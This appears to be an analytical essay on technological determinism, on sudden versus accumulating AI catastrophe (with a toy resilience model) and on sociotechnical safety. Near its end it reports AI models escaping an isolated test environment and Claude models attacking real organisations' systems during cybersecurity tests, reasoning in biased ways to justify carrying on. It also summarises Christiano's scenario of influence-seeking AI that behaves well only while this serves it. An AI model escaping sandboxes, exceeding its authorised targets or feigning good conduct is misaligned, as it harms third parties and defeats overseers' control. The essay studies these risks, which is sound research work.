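Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) treats the two camps as right at different scales. A historian who looks closely finds people arguing over a design, but patterns that hardly anyone chose appear over centuries and continents. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared this to water, where wind and thrown stones explain ripples but not tides. Someone who noticed that high water followed the Moon would have been right, even without knowing how the Moon could pull the sea.

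Dafoe argues that economic and military competition acts on history as the Moon's pull acts on the tides. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device opens a door but compels no one to enter. Dafoe replied that competition forces people through. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one of them uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to those that did.

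The pressure to adopt a technology may take a long time to build. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that adopts the technology grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%. After ten years the first economy is only 10% larger, but it is twice as large after 70 years and ten times as large after 234. A historian who studied only the first decade would conclude that the slower country was free to decide whether to adopt the technology, even though the whole period might show that it had no choice.

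People also act before they have lost anything. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to learn whether it fails without crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and thinks governments do something similar when they imagine a war and reform in advance. This makes the mechanism harder to test, because a government that reforms out of fear of its neighbours can look the same as one that reforms because its leaders admire military power.

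The paper's most prominent condition is scale. Others follow from the mechanism, and together they make a list that one can apply to a case:

- The period is long enough, and the area large enough, for rivals to affect one another.
- At least one group uses the technology.
- The technology makes that group richer or militarily stronger, not just happier.
- That group can reach the others through trade, threats or conquest.
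- The others cannot make up the difference by some other means.
- No authority or agreement stops the competition.

If any of these fails, people have more room to choose, and the constructivists' methods will explain more.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) analyzed two hundred years of data and found that states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They also linked government policies that promote new technology to worries about foreign competition. This is good evidence that rivalry affects the speed of adoption, but it does not show that rivals end up with the same kind of society.

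One of Dafoe's own examples is weaker. He told 80,000 Hours that Britain kept local power stations, which suited its local democracy, until the Second World War made them too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid. But Parliament had legislated for that grid in 1926, so the war cannot have forced the decision.

*War and Technology* (2016), by the historian Alex Roland, argues that people can resist the forces behind military technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on Roland to argue that people act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. It adds that institutions partly create competition. After the atomic bomb, American government and business spent heavily on sciences with military promise, and the recipients had an interest in more funding. Dafoe could accept this, since competition decides which institutions last but not who sets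 them up.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603. Dafoe says the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. The sea protected this choice for about two hundred years, until Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon in 1853. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors began learning Western industry.

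The story that Japan gave up guns comes from *Giving Up the Gun* by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called the case history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock". Many historians of Japan reject the story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their evidence from local records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. At Shiiba, 955 mountain households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

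According to Enomoto, the Japanese mostly stopped shooting one another. Peasants used their guns for hunting and to keep animals off the crops. Lords and peasants seem to have had an informal understanding not to use guns against each other. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village refused a man because villagers thought he was selfish.

Gun-making did decline. Workshops in Sakai, a leading centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year around 1700, and designs changed little. This fits Dafoe's conditions, because a government with no serious war at home or abroad had little reason to pay for better weapons. But the decline is evidence of neglect and regulation rather than a principled refusal of a useful weapon.

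The second half of the story is better supported. Foreign ships put Japan under pressure it could not ignore, and some Japanese had anticipated it. In 1850, after Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, the Saga domain built a Western-style furnace for casting iron cannon, which looks like vicarious selection. But domestic rivals overthrew the shogunate, and foreign pressure alone does not explain which side won.

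### A weapon that a superpower gave up

Biological weapons are a harder test, because President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, in the middle of the Cold War, without waiting for the Soviet Union. An international ban with no system of inspections opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). If a simple version of Dafoe's mechanism were right, the United States would have had to restart its programme or fall behind, but it did neither.

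Two of the conditions probably did not hold. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, so they were of little use on a battlefield. The United States could also deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, and it had a reason for restraint, since its research might have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet programme was also secret. Western governments learned its scale only from defectors around the end of the Cold War, so for years they had less to react to.

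No case could count against this explanation if we call a technology useless whenever states give it up and useful whenever they keep it. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could affect very large areas, so it was not obvious in 1969 that the weapon was useless. A fair test would estimate a technology's advantage before looking at who adopted it. Samuel Bagg, a political theorist, accepts that something like natural selection probably operates on societies, but denies that social scientists need to change their methods much because of it.

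### What selection adds to structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 argument depends on the premise that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. One reason, given in the 2015 paper, is that those who hold back may lose influence to those who do not, so restraint can disappear even if nobody changes their mind about it.

The answer then depends on the period, so the single-actor test has to specify one. In the example of the two economies, the one that holds back is only slightly behind after ten years but far behind after two hundred. An actor who can't prevent a technology may still be able to delay it by twenty years, which could be long enough to develop safeguards.

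Winner adds the possibility that people adjust their goals to what a technology does well. Talk of incentives tends to miss this because economists usually take people's goals as given and look at how the payoffs change. People who adjust their goals in this way may lose something important and still report that they are satisfied. Researchers would not find this harm in surveys, but they would also struggle to prove that the old goals were better.

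In his doctoral work, Dafoe ranked environmental pressures above military and economic ones. A way of life can defeat all its rivals and still ruin the environment it depends on, so success in competition is poor evidence that a technology is safe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies this line of thought to AI. It cites Dafoe's 2015 paper and later work by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), who argue that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory". If AI made states that neglect their people more competitive, such states might spread. Competitive pressure alone does not establish that this will happen, which depends on what AI turns out to do and on whether governments can agree to limit the competition, as they partly did with biological weapons.

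The mechanism also cannot show that any particular form of AI is inevitable, and claiming that one is may do harm. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to believe that some technologies are unavoidable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that such beliefs have real consequences even if technology does not drive history. In an assurance game, each competitor would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, so a shared belief that everyone will go ahead is enough to make them all go ahead.

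Dafoe responds to this worry by arguing that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where that will be hard. Dafoe sees more promise in changing the order in which technologies arrive, and gives the example of the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. Research on AI safety is based on the same hope of changing the order. Dafoe concedes that this is difficult, because someone must see two workable paths, know which has the better consequences, and act before one becomes established in the market.

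## Sudden and accumulating paths to catastrophe

Some catastrophes would leave much less time than others to change the course of a technology. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden route to existential catastrophe from one that builds up over years.

### Two hypotheses

Under Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from AI lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual cause is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, such a system aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes the world's resources to do so and stops anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

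Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions over time. None of them threatens humanity on its own, but together they weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) as a supporter of the decisive view. Ord understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". This leaves room for a gradual path to catastrophe, because Ord is describing the moment when humanity loses its future, which could still come at the end of a long decline.

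Many researchers treat existential risks and social risks, such as bias, surveillance and disinformation, as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns, which he did not think "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some social harms are part of the existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already linked the two subjects by asking how existing AI might contribute to existential risk.

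Kasirzadeh compares the pathways on three points:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| Pattern of spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Moves through particular groups of institutions, where separate disturbances amplify one another |
| Course of development | Accelerates in one direction, with nothing to hold it back | Builds up while society loses its ability to correct itself |

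These features don't have to occur together. One widely used model could cause damage slowly, and many separate trading algorithms can crash a market within minutes, as they did in 2010.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-made propaganda has left people unable to tell what is genuine. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens. Democracies spy on their citizens much as autocracies do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into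 American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Minor errors in AI systems worsen and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

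The argument depends on earlier damage making later shocks worse. Distrust is the clearest example, since the same blackout would do less harm if people believed emergency broadcasts. The fragile markets are another. But Kasirzadeh assumes the job losses and the concentration of wealth, and does not explain why nobody could rebuild after the wars. The new pathogens play no identifiable part in the collapse.

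The trigger is also too large. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The story would be more convincing if the fragile society collapsed after a shock that a healthy one had survived.

### A toy model of resilience

A toy model with invented numbers makes the accumulative idea exact. Let *R* be a society's resilience, from 0 (collapse) to 1 (full strength). In each period the society regains 0.4*R*(1 − *R*), while harms from AI take away a constant amount *d*:

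*R* in the next period = *R* + 0.4*R*(1 − *R*) − *d*

Recovery is small when a society is near full strength, because there is little to repair (the factor 1 − *R*), and when it is badly weakened, because it has little left to make repairs with (the factor *R*). Recovery is greatest at *R* = 0.5, where it is only 0.1.

Ecologists use essentially the same equation for a fish stock with a fixed catch. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the largest catch the stock can sustain as a quarter of its growth rate, here 0.4 ÷ 4, or 0.1.

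| Loss per period (*d*) | Resilience settles near | A shock causes collapse if it takes resilience below | Largest shock society can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.099 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.1 | Nowhere | No shock needed | None |

Suppose *d* is 0.09 and a shock lowers resilience to 0.30. The society then regains only 0.084 per period, less than the 0.09 it loses, so it keeps declining after the shock ends. If the shock had lowered resilience only to 0.40, the society would have regained 0.096 and recovered.

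As *d* rises from 0.064 to 0.099, resilience falls by less than a third, but the largest shock the society can survive falls by five-sixths. This is the strongest point in favour of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, because moderate visible damage can accompany a severe loss of safety. However, the society would also recover more slowly from small shocks, and early-warning signals are meant to detect this slowing.

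If *d* is above 0.1, collapse is certain but may take a long time. When *d* is 0.11, a society that starts at full strength falls to 0.60 after ten periods, 0.49 after twenty and 0.37 after thirty, and it collapses in the fortieth. Between the tenth and twentieth periods it loses only about 0.01 per period, which an observer could easily mistake for a manageable decline.

The model also shows how small harms could add up. Suppose each source of harm takes away 0.018 of resilience per period. One source alone would leave resilience at about 0.95. The society can withstand five sources, which together take away 0.09 per period, but it collapses with six, which take away 0.108. With six, stopping any one early enough would prevent the collapse, so the risk is not structural by the single-actor test. With seven, the risk is structural, because stopping one would still leave six.

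All this depends on the assumption that a weakened society recovers less well. Suppose instead that society regains 0.1 per period at any level of resilience until it has fully recovered. If *d* is 0.09, it gains 0.01 per period and eventually recovers from any shock short of total collapse. If *d* is 0.11, it loses 0.01 per period, but it can reverse the decline at any time by reducing *d* to 0.09. There would still be a limit to the harm society could bear, but there would be no tipping point, or level of resilience below which it could not recover. In the original model, reducing *d* to 0.09 is no longer enough once resilience is below 0.34.

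The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs evidence that damaged societies are worse at repairing themselves. They plausibly are, because repairs take skilled people, money and trust. But West Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly from ruins after 1945. They had outside help, which would not be available if the whole world had collapsed.

### Past collapses and future predictions

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the world is now far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly affect all the others, as happened with COVID-19.

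This reply explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 spread everywhere within months, yet world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. Connections also bring help, such as vaccines developed in one country and used in another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards could fail, insist that permanence needs a separate argument. Even a society that has not recovered after a century might still be able to. The toy model has the same gap because it defines a society with zero resilience as one that regains nothing.

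Another objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms, so the hypothesis is of little use. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI interacts with society, and that it calls for better monitoring. But a realistic description can still be useless for prediction. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds to later work and says it is uncertain how different feedback loops interact. In the toy model, society survives indefinitely at 0.099 if no shock exceeds 0.10, but collapses without any shock at 0.101, a difference too small for any survey of social harms to measure.

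But some decisions don't require that precision. Reducing *d* makes society safer at every level in the model, much as reinforcing a bridge makes it safer even if the engineer doesn't know the exact load that would break it. The objection therefore weakens forecasts more than it weakens the case for precautions, though a government with a limited budget would still want to know which harms matter most.

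### If AI stops improving

Estimates of humanity's chance of survival can depend on which path to catastrophe the estimator has in mind. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider four ways humanity might survive. Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau), or people might ban its development (a cultural plateau). If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems reliably. To estimate the chance of doom, they multiply the chances that each of these fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the chance of doom is 6.25%.

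In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would not rule out an accumulating risk. She compares this risk to financial crises, which arise because many connected banks have lost resilience and no one has corrected it. No single bank has to be powerful enough to wreck the world economy. Similarly, AI systems of limited ability could do harm if institutions everywhere relied on them without suitable safeguards.

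The effect on the estimate could be large. If there is a 50% chance of a technical plateau, and a 10% chance of an accumulative catastrophe in that case, the probability of doom rises by five percentage points, from 6.25% to 11.25%. Whether 10% is plausible depends on where progress stops. If it stops at systems that can do most office work, there would be much more room for harm to accumulate than if it stops at spam filters.

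Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to make people ban powerful AI, just as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks, but finds the argument less convincing for some accumulating risks. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did not lead to stricter rules. Similarly, in the toy model, a society that loses 0.09 per period recovers from every isolated shock smaller than 0.32, and each recovery looks like evidence of strength.

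Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring and resilience tests. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have widely used stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a specified shock. A hospital could similarly switch off its AI systems for a day to see whether the staff could cope. But nobody has an equivalent test for a whole society, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that more work is needed.

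She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, the principle is to avoid policies that have a sufficient chance of doing very serious harm. It doesn't specify whether to assess new AI systems one at a time or together. A regulator who assesses them one at a time will see a clear benefit and almost no added risk from each, and will approve them all, but might find the risk too high if they were assessed together. In the toy model, a regulator who considered each source of harm separately could approve all six, since each alone would leave society at 95% of full strength.

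Vredenburgh describes decisive risks more narrowly than Kasirzadeh does, as the work of agents with centralised control over the means of catastrophe, such as governments with nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only that the events be abrupt and large, so it could include a war that rival automated systems started without anyone intending it. Vredenburgh's description would exclude such a war.

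### Loss of influence without a trigger

In a third kind of catastrophe, people steadily lose influence over their own future without any sudden event. Christiano (2019) calls this "going out with a whimper" in *What failure looks like*. AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than goals they cannot, such as a real fall in crime. In this scenario, police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints so that citizens feel safe. Investors grow richer on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money affects the world. There may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

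Christiano's other ending, "going out with a bang", is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway. In it, some AI systems seek influence but behave well as long as that serves them. Eventually society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures. Christiano also explains why people could not recover, which the MISTER story does not. The influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and would be too sophisticated for people to remove. Like Vredenburgh, Christiano warns that if people deal successfully with small failures, they may not get a warning large enough to make them act.

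*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how catastrophe could accumulate without a triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, and also soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, including that of government, much of the reason to serve people would disappear.

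Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative if people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute if they can no longer meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

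If people's influence fell by 5% a year, it would halve in about 14 years and fall below a tenth of its original level in 45, although no year would look much worse than the one before. Society might meanwhile become more resilient, with better-run power grids and hospitals, and pass every stress test. The toy model tracks whether society keeps functioning but not whose interests it serves, so it cannot represent this outcome.

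*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places gradual disempowerment under Kasirzadeh's heading of accumulative risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event, but its example, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live, includes no such event. *A Polycrisis Threat Model for AI* (Bales, 2025) allows that interacting harms may either cause a catastrophe or together amount to one. The distinction between sudden and accumulating catastrophe still matters for policy, because backup generators and spare staff would help society survive a shock but would not give people back their influence.

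The case that the damage would be permanent is stronger here than in the MISTER story, but it depends on what AI will be able to do. People have usually regained influence by striking, voting, withholding taxes and, as a last resort, revolting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force when nobody needs the workers, and that AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest. If AI proved less effective at policing than they suggest, people could probably still regain their influence.

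### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it, so society appears passive. New technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The paper also suggests that the European Union's welfare systems might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

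The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why it might fail. Resistance also does not always make society safer. A strike that wins good rules reduces the harm, but a violent uprising could be the shock that a fragile society cannot survive. The paper argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. The objection is a good reason to consider more possible futures, but it does not show that catastrophe is less likely.

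### Counting all the routes

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep the routes apart in an estimate. They consider three outcomes existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. The total probability of reaching at least one of them is

*p*(1 − *Q*) + *s*,

where *p* is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if it does, and *s* is the probability of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe.

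Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but invented numbers show why *s* matters. If *p* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *s* is 2%, the total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from *s*. If better emergency planning raised *Q* to 99%, the total would still be 2.1%. In this example, an analyst who considered only large disasters would miss most of the risk.

Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative pathway is less likely than the decisive one. That is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the two are equally likely. Sienicki and Sienicki also do not claim that slow, compounding failures are more likely than a single direct blow. If a government cannot rank the pathways by likelihood, it may have to prepare for all of them.

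For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control over advanced AI, similar to international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. Neither approach would necessarily detect that people were losing influence in a prosperous society. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring that influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and what share of national income goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital. They also propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to work mainly as stopgaps. The more income a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that keep such limits may lose ground to countries that do not.

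## Sociotechnical accounts of harm and the case against model-centred safety

To track how much influence people keep, researchers have to study the organisations that use AI as well as the models. Many think the same is true of safety in general. They call a system sociotechnical if its working parts include people and organisations as well as machines, and they argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the AI model inside it.

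Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day, ten of which show something urgent, and buys a model that ranks them by urgency. The model puts 98% of the urgent ones among the top 90, and a test of the model alone would give the same score however the hospital used the ranking. If doctors still read all 100 the same day, the model's mistakes delay urgent cases by a few hours. If the hospital saves money by leaving the bottom ten unread, it misses an urgent case about once every five days.

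### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who studies aerospace and software accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the engineering version of this claim in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She describes an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything in the plant went wrong. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added catalyst and before it had fully turned up the water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although the computer had done exactly what its specification required.

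Perrow thought that accidents like this were inevitable in some industries. Leveson attributes them to inadequate control over how the parts interact, which she thinks better design can correct. Her model, STAMP, represents a system as levels of control, in which regulators control companies, managers control operators, and operators control machines. Each level gives commands to the one below and needs feedback from it. An analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then considers how each command could lead to one. A command can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly.

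In the hospital, the missing command is the instruction to read the bottom ten scans. Feedback is missing too, because nobody finds out what the unread scans would have shown. If a doctor read a few of them at random each day, the hospital would at least learn how often the model was wrong.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes what can happen when investigators look only for someone who made a mistake. In June 1972 a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler, although the door could look shut when it was not. Investigators recommended a new design, but the company only tried to stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people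 died. Leveson argues that investigators can always trace a chain of events further back, so the "root cause" depends on where they choose to stop.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe applied this approach to AI in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020). AI researchers had mostly understood accidents as departures from what a designer intended. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and argued that this view misses part of how AI systems and their safeguards fail in use. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system. By that definition, a hospital that changes its staffing has changed its AI system, even if the software stays the same. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for framing safety too technically, even though the report recognises the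 need for a system safety approach.

A STAMP analysis requires agreement about what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used the method where such agreement exists, as in aviation, where everyone regards a plane crash as a loss. There may be no such agreement when a welfare office's AI system rejects more claims, because the finance ministry may regard this as a saving even though the claimants regard it as a harm.

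### Who decides what counts as safe

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, took up this kind of disagreement in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that a technology's safety depends on social forces, including unequal power, as well as on its design, so purely technical research is not enough and it matters who helps identify the problems. Wider participation would bring the welfare claimants' losses into the analysis, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh them against the ministry's savings.

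*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for researchers who simplify a social setting to build a technical tool. One is the framing trap, in which designers study the algorithm but leave out the people who act on its output. In 2011, for example, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found only a small increase in releases, much smaller than one might have expected if judges followed the scores. The increase shrank as judges returned to their old habits.

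Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a tool changes the setting it enters, including the goals of the people there. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment on this effect with 2,140 members of the public. In simulated decisions about government loans, participants who saw a risk score became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A more accurate score can therefore lead to worse decisions if avoiding defaults is only one of the programme's aims.

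The other three traps are moving a tool to a setting it does not suit, reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula, and assuming that the best remedy must be technical.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) turned this criticism into a scheme for testing AI at three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In the hospital, a capability test would measure how well the model ranks X-rays. A test of human interaction would examine what doctors do with the ranking, such as whether they read low-ranked scans less carefully. To assess systemic impact, researchers would compare patients' health, staffing and medical training across many hospitals before and after they adopted the model.

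Researchers seldom evaluate systemic impact. Rauh and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most assessed the model without its wider context. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 later evaluations. They found that developers reported little on social impact, and that reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Outside researchers covered some subjects better, but only developers could supply reliable information on others, such as where training data came from.

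Part of the gap is unavoidable. Nobody can observe a model's effect on the supply of radiologists before its release, and by the time the effect appears, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Hospitals and health ministries also hold most of the records needed to measure the effect, so even a thorough developer could not do all this work alone.

### The argument from missing context

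In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument against relying on models to prevent harm. The argument is mainly about misuse. A phishing email, which tricks people into revealing a password, may be an ordinary message that asks the reader to open a link before a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails.

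Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, which a propagandist could then present misleadingly. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work on phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also want outside experts to lead attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from models, because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it can't fix.

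Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless.

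The phishing argument depends on the model doing only a small part of the job. An AI agent that picks the victims, builds the false page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has enough context to recognise a crime. A criminal could still divide the work among several agents so that none sees the whole. But models will lack context less often as users increasingly hand over complete tasks.

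In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor widened their focus from misuse to AI's place in society. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as a separate species. Their position has since changed in some respects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For instance, if AI finds new drugs faster, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials unless those speed up too.

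Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defence among many and consider resilience the most neglected. They take this view partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they do, a society that relied on every model behaving well would be only as safe as the least safe model in common use.

### Dispositions that go wherever the model goes

The case for model-centred safety is stronger for AI systems that act on their own than for those that only write text. If a model tends to ignore limits when a task becomes difficult, that tendency is part of the model, so it may appear in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory where people may not know about it. Context still affects how much damage follows.

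The number of incidents depends on both the safety of the model and the reliability of the barriers meant to contain it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same model and the barriers fail in one organisation in a thousand, or ten in total. If the model does harm in half of those ten cases, there will be five incidents. If it does harm in only 5% of them, there will be half an incident on average. Barriers that were ten times as reliable would achieve the same reduction, but 10,000 organisations would have to improve them, whereas one developer can change the model. However, better barriers would also help against models from other developers.

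The calculation assumes that the barriers fail for reasons unrelated to the model, but a capable model may find the weak point itself. OpenAI's models did this in 2026, when they used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 provide evidence for both views. In each, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by the outside company Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake.

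Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), mainly emphasised the setting. It traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Nobody had properly checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the records closely enough during them. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for its target. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had, "arguably reasonably", treated real systems as part of the exercise.

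In September Anthropic partly withdrew this judgement after a fuller assessment, in which it examined three of the four incidents in depth and reran parts of them to see what would change each model's behaviour. It concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

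| Model | How its reasoning treated the target | What happened with more or clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often in reruns with added signs that it had no permission |
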